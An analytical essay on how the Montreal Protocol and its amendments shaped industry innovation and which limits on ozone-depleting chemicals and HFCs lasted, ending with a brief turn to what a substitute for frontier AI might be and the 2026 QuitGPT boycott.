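Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed the treaty on September 16, 1987, and it took effect on January 1, 1989. It covered five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the British edition of the text, gives the original terms. Each member had to hold its CFC consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it by 20 percent from July 1993 and by 50 percent from July 1998.

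The treaty defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, with each compound weighted by how much ozone it destroys. Because the limit applied to the total, a country could first cut the uses that were cheapest to give up. Producing countries had similar limits on output, but could make a little extra to supply poorer ones. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could wait ten more years to comply. The treaty froze halons without requiring cuts, and it did not limit HCFCs.

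The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to stop importing CFCs from those countries. They would then list products containing CFCs and ban those imports too, and later consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics. From 1993, a member could no longer subtract exports to outsiders when calculating its own consumption. These rules gave companies much less reason to move CFC factories to countries outside the treaty and sell from there.

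Members had to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, with advice from expert panels. They could tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote, if the countries in favor accounted for at least half of members' consumption. The tighter limits would bind all members, including those that voted no. Canceling the 50 percent cut was harder, because the countries in favor had to account for two-thirds of consumption.

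Members tightened the CFC limits twice in the next five years.

| Meeting | Limits on the main CFCs in richer countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze in 1989, 20 percent cut in 1993, 50 percent cut in 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50 percent cut in 1995, phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase-out by 1996 |

The London meeting also added two solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, to the treaty's controls. It created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs developing countries face when they switch to substitutes.

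### The view that substitutes came first

Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, a comparison of the ozone and climate treaties, writes that American industry changed its position in 1986 "apparently" because it had made significant progress on safe substitutes, though he says the reasons "remain unclear". Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, lists the economist Geoffrey Heal among those who think substitutes were available or industry had made a breakthrough. She also quotes a 2002 *New York Times* article that attributed the treaty's success largely to substitutes being "readily available". Dialogue Earth makes the milder claim that technical advances had begun to "grease the skids" for policy long before 1987.

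The milder claim is right about sprays, where companies had replaced CFCs in the 1970s. The stronger claim is harder to defend for refrigerants, since DuPont estimated in its 1986 letter that substitutes were about five years away.

The economist Scott Barrett reached a similar conclusion from theory in 1994. In his model, each country pays for its own pollution cuts, but all countries share the benefits. No world government exists to force a country to join or stay in a treaty, so a treaty lasts only if its members have no reason to leave.

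Suppose a cut costs the country that makes it 5 and gives each of ten countries, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all ten make the cut, each gets 10 and pays 5. But a country that drops out saves 5 and loses only 1, so each has a reason to leave. If the cut costs only 0.8, each country gains by making it, with or without a treaty. Barrett concluded that large, lasting treaties appear mainly when they add little to what countries would have done anyway, and the Montreal Protocol became a standard example.

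Sunstein's account of American policy supports this. In 1987 both the EPA and the president's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that ozone loss would cause more than five million additional skin cancer deaths by 2165. The council found that preventing those deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost, even using industry's cost estimates. Sunstein argues that the United States would have gained from making the treaty's cuts even if no other country had joined.

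These figures are good evidence that the treaty was a bargain for the United States. But they were forecasts of what the cuts would cost, so they don't show that companies already had replacements to sell. A government can reasonably forecast a low cost because it expects companies to find better ways to make the cuts.

The treaty's trade limits make leaving more expensive. If a country that drops out also loses trade worth 5, it saves 5 but loses 6 in total, so it stays. Barrett later suggested that the trade measures had solved the enforcement problem.

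### What happened to patents and scientific papers

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, held the opposite view. He wrote that the treaty was moving industry in directions "that two years earlier had been considered impossible". His evidence was a few press articles. Dugoua used much more data to look for induced innovation, which is research that firms do because a rule or a price has made the old product expensive or impossible to sell.

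She started with 14 HCFCs and HFCs that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. Twelve came from an industry-sponsored study of December 1988, and two were possible ingredients for foam. She then searched the text of 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for their names, which took care because HCFC-22 alone has 39 other names. She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mentioned at least one of the 14. She dated the patents by application date, which is closer to the time of the research than the approval date.

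Both counts were low and nearly flat until 1987, then climbed steeply. But chemical companies might have been patenting more of everything in those years, so Dugoua compared the CFC substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, which are industrial chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde that American law restricts. These have similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. From about 170 of them, she chose the 28 whose trends before 1987 were closest to those of the substitutes.

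This comparison could mislead if companies had moved their researchers from the pollutants to the substitutes. Dugoua found that three-quarters of the organizations with patents on substitutes had never patented anything on the pollutants, so such moves probably had little effect. American rules on the pollutants could also have distorted the comparison. She ended the patent comparison in 1992, before EPA had set a timetable for the rules, and the article comparison in 1995.

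| Change after 1987, compared with other chemicals | Patents | Scientific articles |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly average for each substitute before the treaty | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| Increase per substitute per year | 21 | 13 |
| Percentage increase | about 400 | more than 500 |
| Increase per year, all 14 substitutes counted together | 84 | 49 |
| Percentage increase, counted together | 135 | about 180 |

The smaller percentages come from a second method, which counts each patent only once. The first method counts a patent once for each substitute it mentions, and many patents mention several. The second method compares the whole group of substitutes with a weighted mixture of pollutants that had closely matched it before the treaty. As a check, Dugoua repeated the calculation for each pollutant as if the treaty had covered it, and few showed increases as large.

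The second method gives the safer estimate of how much total research grew, because it avoids the double counting. The first method's figure of 21 also leaves out years in which a chemical had no patents, and including them lowers it to about 17. Even by the lowest estimate, patenting more than doubled.

Patents mentioning HFC-134a rose from about one a year before the treaty to about 30 a year between 1987 and 1990. DuPont and Allied were the most active companies, but 87 percent of the 566 firms that patented something on the substitutes after 1987 had never done so before. These newcomers produced 43 percent of the patents.

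The earlier restrictions on sprays had no such effect. Companies could comply with them by using pumps or cheap gases, and the number of patents on the 14 substitutes stayed low through the late 1970s and early 1980s. So the rule that led to new research was the one that covered uses where companies had no easy replacement.

Dugoua's 2025 version of the study, in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, reaches the same conclusion.

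### Were companies hiding their inventions?

If the Europeans were right to suspect a secret breakthrough, patents might have risen because companies were revealing old work rather than doing new research.

Dugoua reasoned that a company with a hidden invention would have hurried to patent it once the treaty created a market, in case a rival patented it first. That should have produced a burst of applications within a few months. She counted patents month by month and found a gradual rise instead. DuPont and Allied applied for most of their patents after 1989.

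The history by Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, gives another reason to doubt that CFC producers had much to hide about substitutes. They had to test substitutes with customers, such as the electronics makers that used CFCs for cleaning, so secrets were hard to keep. Several producers were also studying the same compounds. And DuPont had published its research on alternatives in 1980, an odd thing to do if it wanted to conceal them.

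The test is less decisive for manufacturing methods, because a company can keep a production process secret for years and never patent it. American law at the time also gave priority to whoever invented something first, even if a rival filed sooner, which made filing less urgent. In the weeks after the treaty, DuPont and Allied did apply for some patents that later inventors cited often. They probably had a head start on parts of the problem, but there is no sign that they were holding back a finished product.

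### Other possible causes

The Antarctic ozone hole made the danger vivid to the public, so companies might have started this research to please their customers. Dugoua checked which uses companies had asked EPA to approve for each substitute. For six of the 14, the only uses were ones consumers never see, such as large industrial chillers and precision cleaning. Patents on almost all of these six also rose sharply after 1987.

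This makes it unlikely that shoppers' preferences for particular products drove the research. Concern for reputation could still have been a motive, because a company worried about its name might want to stop making CFCs for every use, including those shoppers didn't see.

Timing is a bigger problem, because the rise in patents became statistically clear in 1989. By then the Ozone Trends Panel had reported and DuPont had backed a phase-out, both in March 1988, six months after the signing. The comparison chemicals account for general changes in the chemical industry, but not for other news about ozone. Dugoua's estimate also includes the effects of the London and Copenhagen revisions and the national laws that implemented them. So the study is strong evidence that research followed the new restrictions and the expectation of more, but weaker evidence that the 1987 signing alone caused the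 increase in research.

DuPont restarted its research on substitutes in 1986, when it expected regulation but there was no treaty yet. It can take years to get from a laboratory project to a patent application, so the flat trend before 1987 does not mean that nobody was working on substitutes, and some of the later patents may have come from DuPont's earlier work. This also fits induced innovation, but the threat of a rule would have prompted some of the innovation before the rule existed.

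Patent counts are a rough measure. They include minor improvements and patents that only mention a substitute. The most cited patents in Dugoua's collection were for medicines, including an asthma spray that used HFC-134a as its propellant. When she gave more weight to patents that others cited, or to those that mentioned a substitute many times, the count still rose significantly. But patent counts can't show whether a refrigerant was safe, what it cost to make or when it went on sale.

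### Who decided how far the treaty would go?

In 1987 both producers and user industries said that a complete phase-out of CFCs was neither technically nor economically feasible. Three years later governments agreed to one. Falkner thinks companies' technical decisions explain much of this change. Governments never seriously considered running their own research programs to find substitutes, so they depended on the chemical industry to learn what was possible. Falkner calls the influence this gave the industry "technological power".

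The sequence of events supports him. DuPont endorsed a phase-out in March 1988. In April 1989 Hoechst promised to stop making CFCs by 1995, which encouraged the German government to adopt a plan to cut CFC use by 95 percent by the same year. At the London meeting, the European Community wanted a phase-out by 1997, while the United States and Japan preferred 2000, the date the members chose. Hoechst had said it was ready for an early date, but DuPont doubted that 1997 was possible.

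Producers also protected the substitutes they had invested in. They argued that users would be slow to give up CFCs if governments were about to ban HCFCs as well. The London agreement only asked countries to end HCFC use by 2040, or by 2020 if possible. In Copenhagen two years later, governments made limits on HCFCs binding, but American negotiators won permission to use them in air conditioners for large buildings until 2030.

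But companies did not always get what they wanted. The London meeting restricted methyl chloroform despite industry lobbying. Most of the decisions Falkner describes also came after the treaty had guaranteed that CFCs would become scarcer. Falkner is persuasive about the pace of the phase-out and the choice of chemicals, but he does not show that companies would have made the same investments without the treaty, and he accepts that they were responding to social and political pressure.

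Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, models companies that know their research will affect the next rule. First the regulator announces a standard and the companies decide how much research to do. Then the regulator revises the standard after seeing what they have achieved, and the companies compete for customers.

A company in this position has a reason not to innovate, because if it finds a cheap way to comply, the regulator may demand more. It also has a reason to innovate, because if it can comply more cheaply than its rivals, a stricter standard hurts them more. A monopolist has only the first reason. Puller found that with two competitors, the second reason could almost cancel the first. The second reason applies only if the company can keep its advantage. In one simulation, both competitors stopped innovating once 80 percent of what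 each had learned leaked to the other.

Puller offers DuPont as an example of a company that innovated to get stricter rules and raise its rivals' costs. DuPont and ICI had spent heavily on alternatives, while smaller producers were far behind. This explanation fits the years after 1988 better than it fits DuPont's decision to support a treaty. When DuPont asked for a limit in 1986, it had barely restarted its research, so it had no finished invention to persuade governments with. Puller also describes the treaty as calling for a phase-out during the 1990s, but the treaty did so only after the London revision.

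The regulator in Puller's model can see what research has achieved, but governments in the early 1980s mostly could not. In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Parson recalls that earlier studies had put the largest possible cut in American CFC use, at any price, at 25 percent (Rand) or 50 percent (the National Academy of Sciences). People who wanted deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to show that industry was wrong.

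The treaty's expert panels, which UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, set up in 1988, changed this. Andersen and colleagues, several of whom took part in this work, write that Tolba supported including industry and military experts on the technology panel, especially those whose organizations had promised to give up CFCs. Including them probably made the panel more optimistic than industry as a whole, but its members knew from their own work what was possible. In 1989 the panel reported that existing technology could cut the five CFCs by more than 95 percent by 2000. Two years later a second report predicted that CFC use would fall to half its 1986 level by 1992, three years ahead of the London timetable.

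Dugoua explains the tightening by adding induced innovation to Barrett's theory. In the invented example, a cut that costs 5 is too expensive for a lasting treaty. But if governments first agree on an easier cut, companies may learn enough from making it to lower the cost of the next one from 5 to 0.8, which makes that cut easy to accept. In this view, the original treaty was modest because it asked for what industry thought it could manage. It mattered because it was binding and because it made the London and Copenhagen agreements cheaper to meet.

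### What was available in September 1987?

Chemists had known of compounds like HCFCs and HFCs for decades, and a 1934 patent described cooling with one of them. By 1987 the leading substitutes were HFC-134a, HCFC-123 and HCFC-141b, because their vapor pressures were close to those of the main CFCs and they might work in similar equipment. But producers had no commercial experience with them, and the long toxicity tests, the factories and the changes to customers' equipment were still to come.

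Companies expected to solve these problems, but with substitutes that cost several times as much as CFCs. EPA's experts estimated that capturing and reusing old refrigerants and solvents would be cheaper and faster than switching to the new compounds. DuPont estimated that substitutes would arrive around 1991, two years before the treaty's first cut and seven years before the 50 percent cut. Governments and producers could therefore accept the timetable before the products were available.

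Some replacements were already for sale, especially for sprays. Cosmetic and other convenience sprays still made up more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by their effect on ozone, so Europe could still make an easy cut that the United States had already made. Producers sold HCFC-22 in large quantities and HCFC-142b in small ones, but neither could simply replace CFC-12 in existing refrigerators or cars.

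The car makers soon announced together that they would adopt HFC-134a once it was available, although no one was selling it yet and regulators had not approved it. According to Andersen and colleagues, that promise gave chemical companies the confidence to invest well before the treaty would have required it.

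## Did producers accept limits when they had no profitable substitute to sell?

Producers with little to sell instead did accept limits, but usually because governments imposed them. In the cases from the ozone treaty, producers rarely asked for a limit unless they hoped to sell a replacement. Most of the limits imposed on producers without a good substitute lasted because users found another way to do the job. Users who had no good alternative won delays and exemptions.

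The claim that an industry accepts restraint only when it has a profitable substitute can mean three things:

- Producers do not volunteer for limits without one.
- Governments do not impose limits without one.
- Limits do not last without one.

DuPont's reversal is mostly evidence about whether producers will accept limits voluntarily. Other chemicals covered by the treaty provide better evidence of what governments will do and which limits last.

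### Electronics makers give up CFC-113

Electronics makers used the solvent CFC-113 to wash soldering residue off circuit boards. In 1988 chemical companies thought CFC-113 would be much harder to replace than the main CFCs, and the electronics industry had long argued that it could not do without the solvent. The US military, the world's largest buyer of electronics, required its suppliers to clean with CFC solvents, as Falkner notes.

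DuPont backed a phase-out of CFCs that March without a proven replacement for CFC-113, the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. This is only a partial exception to the claim that producers do not voluntarily accept limits without a substitute, because DuPont still hoped to develop one and sell it to the same customers.

The customers did not wait for CFC producers to offer substitutes. Andersen and colleagues report that at a conference in January 1988, AT&T announced a water-based cleaning method that was as effective as CFC-113. AT&T also worked with Petroferm, a Florida company, on a solvent made from natural materials. Frieherr reports in *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* that Michael Hayes, who led Petroferm's research, had previously worked mostly for the petroleum business.

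Other companies stopped cleaning the boards altogether. Solder needs a flux, a substance that helps it stick to metal, and ordinary flux leaves a corrosive residue. Engineers at Ford's factory in São Paulo had used local plants to make a flux that was less corrosive after heating. Their work helped inspire "no-clean" soldering, in which manufacturers leave the residue on the board.

AT&T, Nortel and other companies formed a cooperative with EPA to spread these methods. Its members told their suppliers they would no longer buy parts made with ozone-depleting solvents and would pay more for parts made without them if necessary. World use of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, a drop of 54 percent. The original treaty had not required a 50 percent cut from 1986 levels until 1998.

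Falkner gives three reasons the electronics industry moved so fast. Cleaning was a tiny part of the cost of a finished product, the companies did not depend on chemical makers for their success, and they were used to changing how they made things. The rules that companies expected also mattered. An environmental manager at one large electronics company told Maxwell and Briscoe that "the writing was on the wall" and that it seemed better to move at the company's own pace.

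The limits on CFC-113 stayed in place even though DuPont lost most of the market it had hoped to keep. They probably became easier to defend, because the companies that had once called the solvent essential no longer needed it.

The new cleaning methods also helped governments restrict another solvent, methyl chloroform, in 1990. Its makers objected and had no profitable substitute to sell, but users had several alternatives. The treaty's technology panel had concluded that users could eliminate 90 to 95 percent of ozone-depleting solvents by 2000, and the electronics makers' progress made this believable.

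Much the same happened with European sprays. After the treaty, chemical companies offered HCFC-22 as a replacement propellant, which would have required few changes in the filling plants. Johnson Wax and a few other companies instead chose propellants that did not harm ozone and advertised their sprays as "ozone friendly". Their competitors did not want to be left selling HCFCs, and within about two years the industry had moved to hydrocarbons, so the chemical companies had to write off the propellant business. Converting the plants to hydrocarbons cost more at first, but the gases were cheaper.

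### Greenpeace's refrigerator

Refrigerator and air-conditioner makers worked much more closely with the chemical companies and mostly waited for them to supply a new refrigerant. The use of ozone-depleting chemicals in cooling equipment rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990, while other industries were cutting back.

In late 1991 Greenpeace started a campaign in Germany for refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons such as propane and butane. These gases are flammable, and manufacturers had already rejected them. In June 1992 DKK Scharfenstein, an East German company close to bankruptcy, agreed to build ten refrigerators as a trial. Greenpeace promoted the design under the name Greenfreeze.

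Germany's main refrigerator manufacturers at first campaigned against the Greenfreeze design. The campaign damaged their public image, and they soon adopted the design as the market moved toward it. By 1996, hydrocarbon models made up 90 percent of the German household refrigerator market.

Hoechst had expected to sell HFC-134a for these refrigerators, so the switch seriously hurt its plans. It still stopped making CFCs in 1994, earlier than any other chemical company. This is modest evidence that a producer will keep a promise after the expected profit shrinks, though Hoechst had little choice by then because European governments had set a 1995 deadline for ending CFCs.

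The chemical companies also kept much of the cooling market. Large commercial systems, the biggest part of it, continued to use HCFCs and HFCs. Outside Germany, only a few countries, including Switzerland and the Nordic countries, adopted hydrocarbon refrigerators in those years.

Health and safety rules effectively kept hydrocarbon refrigerators out of the United States. EPA did not accept isobutane, a form of butane, for household refrigerators until December 2011, according to NRDC's *SNAP Petition* (2012). Global warming potential measures how much a gas warms the climate over 100 years compared with the same weight of carbon dioxide. The petition lists it as about 8 for isobutane and about 1,430 for HFC-134a. For almost 20 years after the first Greenfreeze, American rules favored HFC-134a, which chemical companies could sell, over isobutane, which appliance makers could buy cheaply from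 anyone.

Chemical companies eventually lost most of the uses that had once depended on ozone-depleting chemicals. Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only about 15 percent of those uses had switched to HFCs or similar compounds. The other 85 percent had moved to different technologies, contained the chemicals better, or disappeared as people did without the product. These percentages count uses, not sales, so the 15 percent may have included much of the most valuable business. Still, the treaty's limits lasted even though producers had no substitute chemical to sell for most of the uses it covered.

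### DuPont defends HCFCs

HCFCs were a substitute that producers could sell, and DuPont fought limits on them. In 1990 environmental groups wanted Congress to ban many HCFCs in its amendments to the Clean Air Act. DuPont had supported ending CFCs for almost two years by then, but in January DuPont's Dwight Bedsole told a House subcommittee to be skeptical of claims that other technologies could replace HCFCs in all current uses in the near term.

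DuPont argued that other substitutes would not be available in large enough amounts for refrigeration and air conditioning. It also argued, as producers did in the treaty talks, that a threat to HCFCs would keep customers on CFCs longer.

This argument was self-serving, but it had some merit. HCFC-123 does less than 2 percent as much damage to ozone as CFC-12, so a delay in replacing CFCs could have done more harm than the HCFC itself. The argument was weaker for the more damaging HCFCs, and for uses such as sprays and circuit boards, where customers were finding chlorine-free replacements.

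Congress limited HCFCs anyway and included an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used substitute then in production. By 1991 DuPont had accepted the need to regulate the most damaging HCFCs, but it still insisted that the industry needed HCFC-123 for the transition.

DuPont, Atochem and the Italian company Montedison were expanding their HCFC production while they developed HFCs. ICI had the same scientific evidence and sold many of the same chemicals, but it added no HCFC capacity and moved more decisively into HFCs. It told its customers and the British government that an early switch to HFCs was possible and desirable.

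Falkner thinks these strategies helped divide governments. Most European countries began to favor an early end to HCFCs, while the United States and France, the home countries of DuPont and Atochem, defended them. In the mid-1980s, the Americans had wanted strict limits on CFCs and the Europeans had resisted. This reversal is some of the best evidence that what a company has to sell influences which limits it will support.

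Producers did not stop the limits on HCFCs, but they and their customers gained a lot of time. In Vienna in 1995, governments set 2020 as the end date for richer countries, with ten more years to service existing equipment. The treaty's technology panel had found that 2015 was technically possible but considered it too expensive, because much of the equipment would still have years of use left.

### Halons and methyl bromide

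Halons put out fires without leaving water or powder behind, so companies used them to protect computer rooms. The military used them too. The 1987 treaty only froze halon production, but in 1992 governments agreed that richer countries would end it by 1994, two years before CFC production.

Most users did not need a new chemical. Andersen and colleagues report that 90 percent of halon emissions came from testing equipment and training people to use it, and very little came from putting out fires. Gary Taylor, who chaired the committee that set American halon standards, worked with Thomas Morehouse of the US Air Force on the research and demonstrations that made it possible to stop both practices.

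Electronics experts also showed that ordinary water sprinklers could safely protect most electronic equipment. For many companies, the main danger was losing data or having to stop work, and they could reduce that risk by keeping copies of their data and spare computers elsewhere. None of this gave halon producers anything to sell. A research group supported by EPA and the Defense Department kept looking for alternatives for the uses that still had none.

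The halon case is a strong counterexample to the claim that governments wait to impose limits until producers have a profitable substitute. The accounts come from people who were involved in the work and may give users and officials too much credit, but the early end date is documented.

Methyl bromide was harder to give up. Farmers injected it into the soil to control pests, weeds and diseases before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Governments added it to the treaty in 1992 and later agreed that richer countries would end most production by 2005. But the treaty allowed exemptions for "critical" uses, and growers who lacked a good replacement applied for them. American strawberry growers were still receiving exemptions in 2016. Treatments that keep pests from spreading through trade were exempt from the phase-out.

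Governments limited methyl bromide even though some users had no good substitute, then exempted those users for more than ten extra years. The exemptions shrank over time, and the limit stayed in place. Producers could keep selling the chemical in the meantime, but the case for an exemption rested on growers' need for it.

American car makers won a similar delay for CFCs. In 1993 they pointed out that 140 million cars on the road had air conditioners that would need more CFCs. DuPont was planning to stop production in 1994, but the government, worried about angry car owners, asked it to continue for another year.

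### Honeywell and Chemours support limits on HFCs

HFCs replaced CFCs and HCFCs in many uses, but they are strong greenhouse gases. Mack McFarland, the DuPont scientist who had helped change the company's policy in the 1980s, coauthored a 2007 study of how much the ozone treaty had also protected the climate. A 2009 study by the same group estimated the benefit of also limiting HFCs under the treaty.

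By 2013 DuPont supported such a limit. That year McFarland called the scientific case "compelling" in a presentation, *The Montreal Protocol and Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)*, and listed the products DuPont could offer instead. The most important was HFO-1234yf, which DuPont sold as Opteon YF. An HFO (hydrofluoroolefin) is similar to an HFC but breaks down quickly in the air, so it has little effect on the climate. DuPont proposed HFO-1234yf for cars and household refrigerators and was developing other refrigerants for air conditioners and supermarkets.

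DuPont again needed a rule to make customers pay more. In 2012 NRDC put the production cost of HFC-134a at about $8 a kilogram and expected HFO-1234yf to cost $40 to $50. Drivers of cars designed for HFO-1234yf might still refill them with the cheaper HFC-134a, so NRDC asked EPA to allow only certified technicians to buy refrigerants.

McFarland also listed alternatives from other companies, including carbon dioxide and hydrocarbons. DuPont therefore knew that a limit on HFCs, like the earlier limits on CFCs, would not give it the whole market.

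DuPont spun off its fluorochemicals business as Chemours in 2015. That year EPA issued a rule restricting HFCs in several uses. Mexichem Fluor and Arkema, two other HFC makers, challenged it, while Chemours and Honeywell, which also made HFOs, defended it. In August 2017 a federal appeals court struck down the part of the rule that required companies to replace HFCs. According to Justia's *Mexichem Fluor, Inc. v. EPA* (2017), the main problem was that EPA had relied on a law about replacing ozone-depleting substances, and HFCs do not deplete ozone.

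Honeywell complained that, under this ruling, companies had to replace an ozone-depleting chemical only once, even if the replacement turned out to be harmful and a safer one was available. In June 2018 Honeywell and Chemours asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling. They said they and their suppliers had invested more than $1 billion in safer replacements, according to the Climate Litigation Database. Equipment makers including Carrier (2018), Lennox and Rheem supported them, and NRDC filed its own petition. The Court declined to hear the case.

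All four chemical companies had the same climate science, but only Honeywell and Chemours defended the limit in court. The most likely reason is that they had invested in replacements, although Mexichem and Arkema may also have objected to how EPA was using the law. The split resembles the one between ICI and DuPont over HCFCs.

In October 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to add HFCs to the ozone treaty and reduce them in stages. E&E News reported that American industry groups spent much of the first Trump administration urging the United States to ratify the Kigali Amendment, and then lobbied for a domestic law. One of them was the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, the new name of the group DuPont had helped organize in 1980 to resist limits on CFCs.

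In December 2020 Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which requires an 85 percent cut in HFC consumption by 2036. The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in September 2022 with 69 votes, 21 of them from Republicans, according to Grist's *The Senate just approved an international climate treaty with bipartisan support*. John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican who had championed the law, argued that American companies led the world in HFC alternatives. His office predicted in *Kennedy statement on Kigali Amendment passage* that the law and the amendment together would create 33,000 manufacturing jobs. Chemours, which had endorsed the law, said in a press release that Bush (2022) republished that ratification would give American companies "competitive advantages" abroad.

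Companies had other reasons to support the limits. Brookings' *Pivoting from global climate laggard to leader* mentions the progress on alternatives, but also notes that Kigali restricts trade with countries that stay out. Individual states had begun to write their own HFC rules, and companies did not want to follow different rules in each region. These pressures could have persuaded even a company with no substitute of its own to prefer a single national law.

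### The 2026 rollback

The AIM Act lets EPA regulate HFCs in three main ways: shrinking their total supply year by year, controlling how companies manage HFCs and their substitutes, and restricting HFCs in particular kinds of products. In 2023 EPA restricted HFCs in more than 40 categories of products, including supermarket refrigeration. On May 21, 2026, it loosened or delayed several of these restrictions.

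EPA's final rule, *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026), allows refrigerants in new supermarket systems to have a global warming potential of up to 1,400 until 2032, when the 2023 rule's limits of 150 or 300, depending on the system, return. The limit for cold storage warehouses is 700 until then. The rule also extends the deadline to 2030 for some equipment used to make semiconductors, and it lets contractors keep installing home air conditioners whose parts were made or imported before 2025.

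Even the looser supermarket limit excludes HFC-134a, which has a global warming potential of 1,430, and the common supermarket refrigerant that DuPont listed at 3,922 in 2013.

EPA estimated that the changes would save equipment owners $976 million by 2050, or $653 million if it gave less weight to savings in later years. It argued that supermarkets, which typically make a profit of only 1 or 2 percent, would pass almost all their savings on to shoppers. But it did not estimate the dollar value of the harm from additional HFC emissions or of the losses to manufacturers that had already invested in new equipment.

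Those manufacturers were among the rule's main opponents. According to Chemnick (2026), in *EPA’s HFC delay tests Trump’s made in America agenda*, Hillphoenix, which makes carbon dioxide refrigeration systems for supermarkets, had tripled its workforce at a Georgia factory to prepare for the original deadlines. Solstice Advanced Materials, the refrigerant business that Honeywell spun off in 2025, asked EPA to keep as many of the 2023 requirements as possible and suggested shorter extensions. John Hurst, the Alliance's director, told Chemnick that the delay amounted to "rewarding the companies that did not invest".

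In June the Alliance and the main trade group for air-conditioning and refrigeration manufacturers sued EPA. Groups representing distributors and contractors also sued, and the distributors called the new deadlines "legally flawed, economically reckless" (Slone 2026, *HVACR Trade Groups Challenge EPA Refrigerant Rule in Federal Court*). In July, 18 states, Washington, D.C. and New York City filed their own challenge (SEJ 2026, *States, NYC Sue EPA For Relaxing Climate Rule Over Hydrofluorocarbons*).

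Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia manufacturer, wanted looser rules, not the old ones back, and sued because it thought EPA had not relaxed them enough, according to McKenna (2026), *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*.

The lawsuits were still going on in November. In August, the Alliance and the manufacturers' group had asked the court for a faster schedule, which could bring a ruling as early as 2027 (Cheuk, 2026, *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback*).

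The overall cut in HFCs is still in force. On June 22, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear a Georgia refrigerant company's challenge to the law (Foretek, 2026, *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law*). EPA says it must meet the law's requirements "unless and until Congress amends federal law". The rollback could therefore be expensive for the supermarkets it was meant to help. If they install more HFC equipment while the supply keeps shrinking, the price of refilling it will probably rise. The distributors' association gave a similar warning (Contracting Business, *EPA Revises Refrigerant Rules, Ends R-410A Installation Deadline*).

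The rollback shows that a limit can weaken even when producers have a profitable substitute and go to court to protect it. EPA wrote that the 2023 limits had forced more expensive technology on consumers. Limits on CFC-113 did not face the same pressure, because electronics makers had found cleaning methods they were happy to keep. Whether a limit lasts may therefore depend more on how well the substitute suits users than on how much producers earn from it. But the HFC limits would have lacked these defenders if companies had not invested in replacements, and the part that Congress wrote into law has held so far.

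### The cases side by side

The table includes US sprays and CFC refrigerants for comparison. "Producers" means the makers of the restricted chemical.

| Case | Did users have a substitute? | Could producers profit from it? | Was there a binding rule? | What did producers do? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sprays, 1970s | Yes: pumps, sticks and cheap gases | Mostly no | Yes, from 1978 | Asked for delay | CFCs almost disappeared from sprays |
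| CFC refrigerants | Not for most uses until the early 1990s | They hoped to | Yes, from 1989 | DuPont backed a limit in 1986 and a phase-out in 1988 | Richer countries agreed to end production by 1996 |
| CFC-113 | Yes, from about 1988 | Mostly no, though DuPont had hoped to | Yes, from 1989 | DuPont backed a phase-out | World use fell 54 percent from 1988 to 1992 |
| Methyl chloroform | Yes, for most uses | Mostly no | Yes, agreed in 1990 | Lobbied against it | Governments restricted it anyway |
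| German household refrigerators | Yes: hydrocarbons | No; Hoechst wanted to sell HFC-134a | On CFCs, but not on HFCs | Hoechst stopped making CFCs in 1994 | Hydrocarbons had 90 percent of the market by 1996 |
| HCFCs | For some uses, with HFCs on the way | Yes, from HFCs | Yes: US law in 1990, treaty in 1992 | DuPont resisted; ICI favored an early switch to HFCs | A slow phase-out |
| Halons | Yes, for most uses | Mostly no | Yes; a freeze, then a phase-out | Users and officials led the change | Production ended in richer countries in 1994 |
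| Methyl bromide | Not for some crops | Little | Yes, with exemptions | Kept supplying exempt users | Some growers used it for more than ten extra years |
| HFCs in the United States | Yes, but often at a higher price | Yes, for companies with HFOs | Yes, from 2020; a court struck down much of an earlier rule | Honeywell and Chemours backed limits; Mexichem and Arkema sued | The 85 percent cut stands, but EPA has eased some limits on use |

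## What would a substitute for frontier AI be, for its users and for its makers?

Older and smaller AI models can already replace frontier AI for everyday jobs such as drafting an email. But people who quit a chatbot in protest often move to a rival's frontier model, which does nothing to slow the training of stronger ones. The most profitable replacement for the companies that make frontier models would be one that is just as capable and that they could show to be safe, but nobody knows how to make one yet. Existing replacements would probably earn today's leading companies less, and each would leave part of the danger in place.

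### The boycott of ChatGPT

The most visible boycott of an AI product, QuitGPT, began in January 2026 and targeted OpenAI's ChatGPT. Its organizers were angry that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given millions of dollars to MAGA Inc., a group that supports President Trump. In the interview *Raving Against the Machine*, they demanded that OpenAI's executives stop such donations. They also wanted the company to refuse to provide AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. "We are not an anti-AI movement," they added. A second campaign, Resist and Unsubscribe, asked people to cancel Amazon Prime and other technology subscriptions and also sent supporters to QuitGPT.

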